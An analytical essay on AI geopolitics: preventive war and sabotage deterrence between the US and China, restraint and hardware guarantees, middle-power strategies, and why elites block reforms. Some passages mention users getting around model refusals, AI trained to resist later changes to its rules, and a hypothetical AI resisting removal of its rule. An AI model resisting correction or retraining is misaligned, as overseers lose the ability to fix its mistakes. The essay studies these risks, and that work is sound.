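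These studies also mostly compare states with and without the weapon, whereas the five-period example is about the time before the change. *Unfair fights* is closer to that question because it studies states whose rivals were seeking nuclear weapons. It finds that the risk of preventive conflict is greatest when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state, and lower when the rising state is about to overtake its rival. On this evidence, the United States would be more likely to attack a much weaker adversary's AI programme than China would be to attack the American one.

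The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. During its monopoly, the United States was in B's position, with an advantage that was certain to shrink and a rival that could not credibly promise what it would do afterwards. Some people favoured attacking first, as the model would suggest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, and it did not attack China in the early 1960s either, though it seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme.

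Goodwill aside, the United States had good reasons not to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, while it alone had nuclear weapons. It had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953, so the end of the monopoly seemed further off than it was. Nor did the monopoly give the United States its way in every crisis, since the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

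The end of the American nuclear monopoly shows that a large, foreseeable shift in power does not make war inevitable. It is much weaker evidence that an AI gap would be safe. The monopoly lasted four years, while the American lead in released AI models is between four and nine months, so governments would have less time to think. But a rival has less reason to fear a short lead, unless that lead is about to grow very quickly.

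Surprise may matter more than the size of the gap. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* examines every case since 1945 in which a state used nuclear threats to make another change its behaviour. When the target could foresee and avoid a crisis, the two sides' arsenals did not predict who won, because states had already taken them into account. Nuclear capability would be expected to affect the outcome when the threat came as a surprise. A state that kept a powerful AI secret until it needed it would create such a surprise.

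### Who expects a preventive war over AI

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and two RAND researchers among those who think it least likely. In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that would push a state towards such an attack and ask which apply to AGI.

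The risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI sums up the RAND answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It adds that explaining to governments how much AI could change the world may be necessary for good policy, but could also convince a leader that waiting is too dangerous. In the five-period example, a briefing that raised B's estimate from 20% to 40% would turn peace into war even if A's technology stayed the same.

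Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over a rival's progress in AI, and reasons to worry that it might. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race could also make a crisis in Taiwan more likely to end in war, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

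Root's game theory gives more reason to worry about sabotage than about open war. In Root's simplest model, China and the United States each choose once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of striking first makes the rivalry more unstable. This result follows from the payoffs Root assigned, so it is a warning about what could happen, not an estimate of how likely it is.

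Nearly all of this research is about great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars deserve more attention because they can draw great powers in. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. States also test military AI in these smaller wars, and a successful test can convince a distant great power that it is falling behind. Kempkey and colleagues note that no proxy war led to a great-power war during the Cold War, but they attribute this to careful and sometimes lucky management by leaders who had hours rather than minutes to decide.

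A deliberate Chinese or American attack to stop the other's AI seems unlikely at the end of 2026, because the lead is only several months, the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the attack might not work. The risk would rise sharply if one side's AI visibly began to pull away. Covert sabotage is more plausible than an open attack, because it takes less to carry out and the attacker can deny it.

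### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn that last possibility into a source of stability. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and no state makes such a bid because it expects to be sabotaged. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already close to MAIM because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

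In principle, mutual deterrence would reduce the danger, because a state that feared being left behind would have an option short of war, and a state tempted to race ahead would know that it would probably fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage: the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But none of those targets could retaliate on the scale that China or the United States could. According to the same paper, the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

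*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND researcher, doubts that either condition holds. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Unlike a nuclear missile crossing a border, a model becoming somewhat better at AI research could go unnoticed, since the data centre that trained it may look the same as it did a month earlier.

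Suppose that in the five-period example, B's odds will fall to 10% unless sabotage keeps them even. B prefers waiting to war only if the chance of the fall is at most about 31%, so the sabotage has to work at least 69% of the time, even if it costs B nothing. If it costs B 10, it has to work 75% of the time. A small chance of disrupting a training run would not be enough to keep B from attacking.

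Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes could back up a threat to disable them. Every rival would then have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war. But leaving a company's systems open to foreign spies also makes its models easier to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear escalation steps, transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities. These measures would reduce the harm from a strike and the chance of a misunderstanding, but they would not settle what counts as a rival going too far.

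### Demonstrated restraint

Patell and Guest ask whether a leading state could instead convince its rivals that they would be safe. They focus on the United States, which would keep its AI but show that it would not use the technology to threaten other countries' survival. They claim that rivals might attack because they believed a decisive advantage was possible, not that it actually is.

Ordinary diplomatic promises have two problems, one of which Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*. A promise has to bind the state that made it even after that state becomes far stronger, so penalties that look serious today may not matter later. In the five-period example, A has to leave B 180 after the first period if the odds stay even, but only 20 if B's odds fall to 10%. A therefore gains 160 from using its new strength, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 160.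 If AI made everything in dispute ten times as valuable, the penalty would have to grow tenfold too.

The *type-shift problem* is that a state's intentions may change. A rival might trust the current American president but worry about the next one, or about how having so much power would change either of them. After the US government reversed its June order on Anthropic's models within eighteen days, a rival could reasonably wonder how long an American assurance about its survival would last.

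A public pledge makes it embarrassing for a government to break its word, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power over a state that dominated them all. Spending a lot of money to show good intentions is even less useful than a pledge, because an aggressive government would also spend it and would have more to gain by avoiding an attack until it was ready to dominate its rivals.

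A penalty that a state could avoid only by keeping its promise would work better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The United States would have to put enough chips there for the loss to hurt, which would be politically difficult. A dominant United States might also take them back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

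Some of their less exotic proposals concern American institutions. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and the military could hide fewer AI weapons programmes from Congress. The wording of a first-strike rule would matter, because an earlier bill covered combat that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be over much sooner. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to think such weapons were close.

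More ambitiously, the United States could make it impossible for its systems to attack. Developers could train AI models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or build missiles that switch off in a rival's airspace. Patell and Guest acknowledge the difficulties. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and a model that refused to plan an attack might still help design a successor that would plan one. A rival would have to be sure that no secret data centre held a different model. Training AI systems to resist later changes to their rules could also make dangerous mistakes harder to correct.

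Reassurance is easier when rivals are uncertain. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that A will get it if so, and a 90% chance that A would then use it against B. The combined probability is about 38%, which is above the threshold of 31% in the example. If A's measures persuaded B to lower the last figure to 70%, the combined probability would fall to about 29% and B would wait. This is the best argument for restraint, since even imperfect promises can be enough, though not for a rival already convinced of the worst.

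### Guarantees of a balance of power

A state could promise not to acquire an overwhelming advantage, rather than promise not to use one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how hardware on AI chips could make such promises easier to check. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip would record or restrict what the chip did, so a rival could verify a limit without seeing the models. Aarne and Petrie describe seven ways to preserve a balance, several of which need no new hardware.

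| Guarantee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Limit the size, data or computing used in training | Better algorithms get more out of the same inputs |
| Limit each side's total data-centre computing | Requires reliable tracking of chips from factory to data centre |
| Limit what the models are able to do | Tests have to withstand deliberate cheating |
| Share the leading models | If chips are to enforce it, the states probably need a third party both trust |
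| Give each side a veto over the other's AI | A veto aimed only at new frontier models is hard to build |
| Develop all frontier AI in one joint project | States have to give up their own frontier projects |
| Keep armed forces near their present size | AI may strengthen forces without new weapons, for example through cyberattacks |

In the five-period example, these guarantees limit how far B's odds can fall, so they address the cause of the war more directly than a promise of good behaviour does. Sharing models would address it most fully, but would also demand the most of the leading state. In June the United States would not let even close allies keep access to Mythos 5, and a balance of power would require it to share comparable models with China.

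A leading state might prefer to offer what Aarne and Petrie call a *sovereignty guarantee*. The state would keep its lead but promise not to develop technology that could defeat other states' nuclear weapons, or not to deploy powerful new weapons for attack. Lagging states have reason to want more, because if they accept this and later discover an unforeseen threat, they will be much weaker when they try to renegotiate. They therefore have the most bargaining power before the gap opens.

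The hardware is not ready, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it may take several more years. Rivals would also have to trust the factories that made it. Aarne and Petrie suggest inspecting one in every thousand finished devices at random. This inspection would have about a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, so they want several other checks as well. Some kinds of cheating would require far fewer devices, and one compromised chip could be enough to copy a powerful model out of the controlled system.

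The United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach a similar agreement in 1946. The Americans offered to place atomic energy under international control and to give up their bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each feared that the other would keep its advantage after getting what it wanted. AI chips can record some violations that inspectors in 1946 might have missed, but states would still have to agree on which side gives up its advantage first.

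A state can reduce the danger without any agreement by making itself harder to defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI progresses. The same reasoning applies to a state that is behind. In the example, B would have no reason to attack if its preparations kept its later chance of winning at 40% instead of letting it fall to 10%. B would have to complete these preparations before A's AI was ready, and A might mistake some of them for preparations to attack.

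## Choices open to states that depend on foreign AI

Most governments will neither lead in AI nor be able to threaten the leader, and they will buy AI from abroad on terms that someone else can change. A state *depends* on foreign AI when losing it would do serious harm and the state could not replace it in time. Middle powers, which have substantial economies and armed forces but build no leading frontier model, have much more to bargain with than poorer states do.

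### What each side can withhold

A supplier can withdraw its service, as happened in June 2026, or give foreign customers an older model. It may also be able to monitor its customers' activity. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that the US Cloud Act applies to data held abroad on American-owned servers. A supplier can also raise its price. If moving a ministry to another supplier would cost $30 million and the contract runs for three years, the current supplier can charge almost $10 million a year extra before leaving becomes worthwhile. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that switching will become more expensive as foreign AI moves from offices into factories, because data will build up in the supplier's systems and workers will learn skills that fit only one platform.

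A government can also lose the chance to check the AI it is buying. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) cited a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but had since dropped the request.

American companies in turn depend on chip-making machines, optics, wafers and memory chips from Europe, Japan and South Korea, as Brookings points out. Other states can offer minerals, military bases, large markets or diplomatic support. But most of this leverage works slowly. A company can switch off a model in an afternoon, while halting deliveries of chip-making machines reduces the supply of chips over months or years and leaves existing data centres running.

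The best test so far of leverage from a supply monopoly is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. According to the blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, this monopoly gave Europe almost no influence in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because the United States could retaliate in defence, finance and trade. Using a monopoly can also destroy it. Liu recounts that South Korea built up its own producers of chip-making chemicals after Japan restricted exports of them in 2019. Amadori and co-authors, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), expect the superpowers to replace foreign chip suppliers within a handful of years. This kind of leverage is therefore strongest before it is used, and it probably won't last.

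### Aligning with one superpower

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes committing to one superpower as the most coherent choice for many middle powers. An aligned state gets good models quickly without paying to develop them. The United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre initiative, and gained access to advanced models in return. Chatham House calls the country a valued partner rather than a vassal, but adds that an aligned state may have to adopt its patron's rules and will lose access to the rival's technology.

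Aligning with the United States does not guarantee a state access to the best AI models. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, in late June, while Washington was still restricting Europe's use of those models. Membership may also limit a state's other partnerships. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, which may never have been sent, saying that members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a project run by America's allies.

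Aligning with a superpower carries higher stakes if superintelligence is possible. Amadori and co-authors call this choice the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power backs a superpower and hopes that its patron will develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then respect the middle power's sovereignty. If the patron does not do all of this, the middle power has no recourse.

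If a government gives its patron a 60% chance of being first, and an 80% chance of meeting each of the other three conditions once it has met the earlier ones, then the bet on that patron has about a 31% chance of succeeding. But neutrality would not remove most of the risk, since a great-power war or a loss of control over AI would hurt neutral states too. Aligning with the patron is a bad bet only if it makes one of these disasters more likely, or if the winner would treat a neutral state no worse than an ally. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Amadori and co-authors, proposes that middle powers avoid the bet through a binding agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

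### Bargaining with the threat of turning to the rival

A state can also try to make its support conditional. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, a plan published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson starts from the idea that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China. Davidson argues that the allies should keep supplying the United States, but demand in return the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, they should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

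Davidson also suggests that states make a cut-off more expensive in advance by hosting American AI companies' data centres, using a lot of AI and buying shares in the companies. This might give little protection on its own, since a data centre in France would not have stopped French officials from losing access in June. At most, it would have given Anthropic a stronger reason to lobby for them afterwards.

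The states with the most to withhold would struggle to make a believable threat to turn to China. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence, and Japan would be arming the state it fears most. Chinese models are also several months behind American ones, and China is considering export controls of its own. Brookings expects that even a mild attempt at independence could lead Washington to put conditions on chip sales, tighten cloud contracts or use its security ties to discourage participation. It therefore advises allies not to use their place in the supply chain to put pressure on Washington.

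guywj thinks the threat has failed only because countries have made it one at a time. A coalition could combine Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Canadian energy, and the United States would find it harder to punish everyone at once. The difficulty is keeping the coalition together. Suppose its members have a 60% chance of winning guaranteed access for all of them. If Washington privately offers one member certain access, that member does better by leaving, and so would any of the others. The offer costs Washington little, and each departure weakens those who stay.

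Even a successful bargain might not last. The United States needs its allies' chips now but might not need them once it has superintelligence, so its promise of access has the same commitment problem as a rising state's promise to its rival. Davidson suggests kill switches that would let the allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. This would make the promise credible, but the United States would have to let foreigners threaten its most valuable assets, and a hacker or a reckless ally might trigger the switches. The United States might also be strong enough to refuse such a demand by the time the public considered it reasonable.

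### Hedging between suppliers

Japan buys American chips, cloud services and frontier models, but also develops Japanese-language models for its government. Chatham House uses Japan as an example of hedging, in which a state combines several suppliers with some capacity of its own so that it can switch if one supplier fails. Hedging requires skilled staff and contracts that keep the state's systems compatible with more than one model, and it may make every supplier suspicious.

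Two suppliers protect a state only if they are unlikely to fail together. If each has a 10% chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, and the two decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If one government decides for both companies, the chance of losing both is close to 10%. The European Union benefited somewhat from a second American supplier in the summer of 2026, since it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. But the US government had delayed OpenAI's next model as well.

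Adding a Chinese supplier would spread the risk better. But the policy researcher Anton Leicht warns in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that a state settling for cheaper Chinese models could regret it if restricted American models later became essential for security.

A state that hedges can also remain dependent on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls. A stockpile of chips would reduce that exposure for a few years.

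Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about states between the two superpower camps. The superpowers cannot easily verify each other's AI, so a technically capable state that both trust could test and certify systems for them. This role would give the state influence over rules, though a respected tester can still lose access to the models it wants to use. Tran's main cases are South Korea, Singapore and India.

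### Building a frontier model together

A state can end its dependence on foreign models only by building its own. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a coalition of democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years, but offers these figures as rough guesses.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About three million advanced chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
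| Energy subsidies, dividends and other payments to keep voters' support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht's budget is far larger than the cost usually quoted for training a model, which the OECD's AI policy site puts at hundreds of millions of dollars today and perhaps several billion within a few years. The budget also covers the experiments that come before a successful model, the AI agents that do much of the research, and the buildings. The staff would include about seven founders with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others. Many of them would be hired from American companies and would bring those companies' methods.

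The European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founding members. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they value their ties with the United States too much. Members would have to irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure, so that Washington could not easily buy one of them off.

The project would still need American chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which the coalition would restrict supplies of chip-making machines and materials if Washington stopped chip sales. The threat would be aimed partly at Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and has influence in Washington. The threat might work while American officials think the project will fail. Once the project began to succeed, they would have more reason to stop it, and the coalition would have used its best bargaining asset to protect a single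 project. Leicht thinks the project could have a frontier model about two years after launch if everything went well.

Europe has the money for a $500 billion project. Spread over four years, that sum is about 5% of what European public authorities alone spend on purchases, by Brookings' figures. But governments have shown no sign of spending it this way, and Leicht does not expect the project to happen. In July the European Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money for new AI data centres, and Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that 80 companies presented projects worth just over €3 billion at a Paris conference in December.

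Leicht also rejects the cheaper option of building a model that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that if the United States restricts access to its best models, the follower will have nothing to copy and its model will be too weak to matter, and if access stays open, buying it is cheaper. This argument overlooks short or partial cut-offs, the kind that has occurred, during which a follower model could be useful. But Chinese open-weight models can already handle routine work during such a cut-off at almost no cost, so a European or Japanese follower would be worth paying for mainly if China stopped publishing its best weights.

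### Specialising in one part of the supply chain

A state that cannot build everything might make itself hard to replace in one area, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan with the chip manufacturer TSMC. On a smaller scale, Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to Liu.

A state that specialises in one part of the AI supply chain has to guess which part will still matter in ten years, and then keep control of it. Chatham House calls the 2014 sale of the British AI company DeepMind to Google, for over $500 million, a major strategic loss. A specialised state also still depends on other countries for the rest of the supply chain. The example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, shows that even a complete monopoly may bring more income than influence.

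Some states could specialise in using AI rather than supplying its parts. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that adapting frontier AI to government and industry is the race that middle powers can still win. Brookings recommends focusing on hospitals, power grids, ports and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the AI than about its price. China would be very hard to beat in ordinary factory automation, since it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

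### Could access alone keep a country prosperous?

A country might stay rich by importing AI if using it pays better than making it. Davidson bases this hope on two premises. The first is that AI companies will keep only a minority of the gains, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, workers, expertise, suppliers and trusted brands, and the people and companies that provide these resources will take the rest. The second is that most of these resources are outside the United States.

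The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because if slightly more than half of the gains go to the owners of other assets, and slightly more than half of those assets are abroad, other countries are guaranteed only about a quarter of the gains. The table assumes that all the AI companies are American.

| Share of gains AI companies keep | Share of other assets outside the US | Share of gains going abroad |
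|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 56% |
| 20% | 30% | 24% |
| 70% | 70% | 21% |
| 70% | 30% | 9% |

The first premise depends on competition. If several companies sell similar models, customers can use one company's offer to bargain with another. If one company's models become much better than the rest, or if governments allow only a few companies to sell the best models, prices can rise until the seller takes most of the benefit. AI companies could also enter other industries, for example by designing drugs instead of renting a model to a drug company. People also earn less from their expertise once AI can supply it.

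Early financial figures offer some support for the premise that AI companies earn low profits. Anthropic told investors to expect about $559 million in operating profit on second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, a margin of 5%, according to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*. But AI companies spend heavily on training their next models, so they may be accepting low profits now to gain a dominant position later.

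The second premise would fail if AI and robots let the United States make at home what it now imports. It could also fail if American investors bought the foreign manufacturers. If they bought a German robot maker, for example, the factory would stay in Germany but the profits would go abroad. A country that relies on this argument therefore has good reason to start screening foreign takeovers before the factories' value is widely known.

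Access to advanced AI is still valuable even if the premises hold only in part, because other countries would need it to keep up with a fast-growing leader. But a country could become richer through imported AI and still have to give in to its supplier's demands if the supplier threatened to stop the service.

### Building respect for sovereignty into AI

Davidson's fallback proposal is that superintelligence should refuse to help any government conquer or control other countries. The United States could still become far richer than its allies, but it could not use its AI to take their territory or interfere in their politics. In return, the allies would cooperate economically and would not attack American data centres. Davidson argues that Americans might give up little under this arrangement, since most of them do not want to rule other countries.

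The US would find it very hard to give a firm guarantee, because its government could retrain the model, switch it off, build a new one without the rule, or send soldiers to destroy the computers it runs on. To rule all of this out, the country would have to permanently hand political and military power to an AI, which many people would reasonably consider insane. Other countries would have to do more than inspect the model to verify the guarantee. As Davidson notes, they would have to judge who would win a civil war between the AI and those trying to remove the rule.

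A rule that every AI model in an army must refuse to plan an illegal invasion may be useful even if a president can order the models retrained. Retraining takes time and involves people who might object or leak the order. US allies can ask for such a rule now, but their influence will probably shrink as the American lead in AI grows. Davidson suggests that they demand to see the written rules for AI systems in the US government and press for military AI that obeys international law.

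The ban would also need careful wording, because one that covered only attacks would not stop a supplier from doubling its price or threatening to cut off a hospital system. Davidson also proposes training superintelligence to give other countries equal access, which would address this problem but require much more of the United States. Neither measure would remove the separate worry that a foreign model secretly serves its maker.

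### What remains for low-income states

The poorest countries have few of these options. They cannot fund a frontier project, few of them make anything that chip factories need, and their markets are so small that threatening to buy elsewhere would give them little leverage. In *AI Grand Strategy*, Leicht warns that even their move into skilled digital work may not help, because AI could disrupt those jobs. Leicht and Ball's advice to specialise in adoption assumes working institutions. *The Race Worth Winning*, the Foundation for American Innovation's edition of their paper, says that middle powers have a functioning economy and bureaucracy to transform, unlike the least developed nations.

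Some poor states have minerals, and all have a vote at the United Nations, but their best opportunity may be the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States has announced an AI export programme with financing through the World Bank and other lenders, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help importing countries use AI in public services, according to Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. China offers open-weight models and membership of its new AI organisation. Kazakhstan, which is not a poor country, has joined both that organisation and Pax Silica. A poorer government might try joining both as long as Washington tolerates it.

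### Proposals to share access and benefits

Sharing everyday AI would be cheap because most of a model's cost comes before the first customer. The OECD's site compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. At the $15 per employee per month worked out earlier for Fable 5, a donor could supply 100,000 officials in poor countries for $18 million a year. Connections, staff training and support would be extra, and might well cost more than the model.

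In June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. That would give more countries access, but not poor ones. Schemes that give access in return for contributions, which Leicht and Brookings both suggest for their coalitions, would also leave out poor countries.

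In September, 22 leaders, including those of Kenya and South Africa, made a broader appeal by signing a statement on frontier AI. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the leaders want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted ways of testing AI, so that the gap in benefits does not widen. They also want the United Nations to explore a new institution for setting standards. The statement is not binding, and the leaders asked only for a share of the knowledge needed to judge AI, not for a share of the AI itself. The American and Chinese leaders, who would have the most to share, did not sign.

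States that lead in AI have reasons to be reluctant to share it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht considers a plan for open models that would trail the frontier by about four months. American officials would object that terrorists and hostile states would get the models too, and American companies would have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it. A government that shares its best AI also gives up the power to withhold it, which it may value more than the revenue.

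These objections are strongest for models that can break into computer networks and weakest for those that help a clinic or a tax office. Sharing the more benign models is in a leading state's own interest, since it gains customers and keeps its rival out. The leading state may also be safer, since the next pandemic could begin in a country that cannot afford an AI advisor like the one in Shulman's scenario.

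## Why a ruling group may reject advice that would help its country

A government with an excellent AI advisor can still reject the advice that would help its country most. This is puzzling even if its rulers are selfish, because a richer country yields more tax. They could carry out a good reform, keep part of the gain and leave everyone better off.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements should settle on the most productive arrangement, whoever holds the rights initially. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) asks why politics so often turns out differently. Rulers may simply be wrong about which policies work, in which case better advice would help a great deal. Acemoglu thinks conflicts of interest matter more. No court stands above a government, so nobody can force whoever holds power to keep a bargain.

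### Why a country cannot pay its rulers to accept

Rulers who stay in power cannot credibly promise to leave new factories alone once investors have built them. If they step down instead, they cannot rely on their successors to keep paying them, because they can no longer punish a broken promise. The same commitment problem can push a declining state into war, except that here both parties live in one country.

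A dictator who is offered immunity in return for giving up power today has reason to doubt that it will last. Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990 but kept command of the army until 1998, when he became a senator for life with immunity from prosecution. British police arrested him in London that October on a Spanish warrant, and Chilean courts later removed his immunity.

Acemoglu's argument has some experimental support. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory game in which groups did better overall when players had more ways to bind themselves to a deal, even if using them meant redistributing political power. Laboratory subjects do not risk prison for losing power, so the experiment tests the argument's logic more than its importance in real governments.

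### A reform that rulers would refuse

Suppose a country's rulers take 20% of a national income of 100 and run a 5% risk of losing office each year. They can expect to last 1/0.05 = 20 years, so they would collect 20 × 20 = 400 in total. Their AI advisor recommends opening protected industries to competition and making the courts independent. This would raise national income to 130, but it would also raise the rulers' yearly risk of losing office to 15%, because new business owners and judges wouldn't depend on them. The rulers would then collect 26 a year for an average of 6.7 years, or about 173 in total, so they reject the advice.

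To collect 400 before losing power, the rulers would need 60 a year, which would leave everyone else with 70, less than the 80 they had before the reform. So at least some of the compensation has to come after the rulers have lost power. A pension of 17 a year for the 13.3 years of office they expect to lose would make up the difference, and the country could easily afford it because the reform brings in 30 a year. But their successors would gain 17 a year by stopping the payments. Even if the successors promised all 30, the rulers would accept only if they thought the chance of being paid was above 57%.

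The rulers would take the advice without any pension if the reform raised their risk of losing office to less than 6.5%. They would also take it if refusing became dangerous enough, which could happen if neighbouring states grew stronger by following similar advice. Refusing would be worth less than 173 if this added more than about 6.5 percentage points a year to the risk of losing office after a refusal.

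These calculations assume that the rulers value future income as much as present income and receive nothing after losing power. Impatient rulers are easier to persuade, because the extra income comes immediately while the risk of losing power builds up over years. They accept the advice if they value next year's income at less than about 78% of this year's. They would refuse more often if losing power meant prison or execution.

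### Railways in Austria and Russia

Elites may block innovation even when it would raise output, because it can erode the advantages of those already in office. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) calls this the political replacement effect. Losing money is not enough to explain why elites block innovation, because landowners who expected factories to lower their rents could allow the factories and tax them, as long as the landowners kept power.

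Acemoglu and Robinson expect elites to accept innovation when political competition is strong, and also when they are so entrenched that innovation hardly threatens them. They expect blocking to be most likely between these extremes. The reform example has the same pattern. Since the reform raises the rulers' income by 30%, they will tolerate at most a 30% rise in their risk of losing office. If that risk were already 40% a year, they would accept an increase to 50%, because they would probably be gone soon anyway. Very secure rulers would accept the reform because it would add almost nothing to their risk. Acemoglu and Robinson also find that threats from abroad make blocking less likely.

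The theory's best-known cases are the railways of the Austrian and Russian empires. The banker Salomon Rothschild applied to build a line in Austria, and Emperor Franz I refused for the reason the theory predicts. He saw the line as a danger to absolutism and the monarchy, according to *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, a short history of the Habsburg railways.

But Franz's successor, Ferdinand I, approved the plan, and trains were running between Vienna and Brno by 1839. According to the railway news site RailTarget, a state-funded network began in 1841, seven years before revolution forced any change in how Austria was governed. A new emperor was enough to reverse the decision, so Franz's own judgement of the danger probably mattered as much as the monarchy's interests.

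The Austrian state also took steps to reduce the threat that railways posed to it. Passengers at first had to collect a permit from the police the day before travelling, have it stamped at their destination, and hand it back on their return. Architects kept Vienna's East Station low so that guns in the nearby Arsenal would have a clear line of fire into the city centre during an uprising.

The Russian case fits the theory less well. In January 1835 the engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner proposed lines linking St Petersburg, Moscow, Nizhny Novgorod and Kazan. In return he wanted a twenty-year monopoly on building railways in the empire, free state land and permanent ownership of the lines. Kolpakov (2021), in *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*, shows that the objections came mainly from ministers and were mainly about money. The finance minister, Egor Kankrin, doubted that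 trains would carry goods cheaply enough to make a profit, and wars had left the treasury deep in debt. Kankrin also worried about unrest among peasants who earned a living by carting goods. That worry is closer to the motive in the theory.

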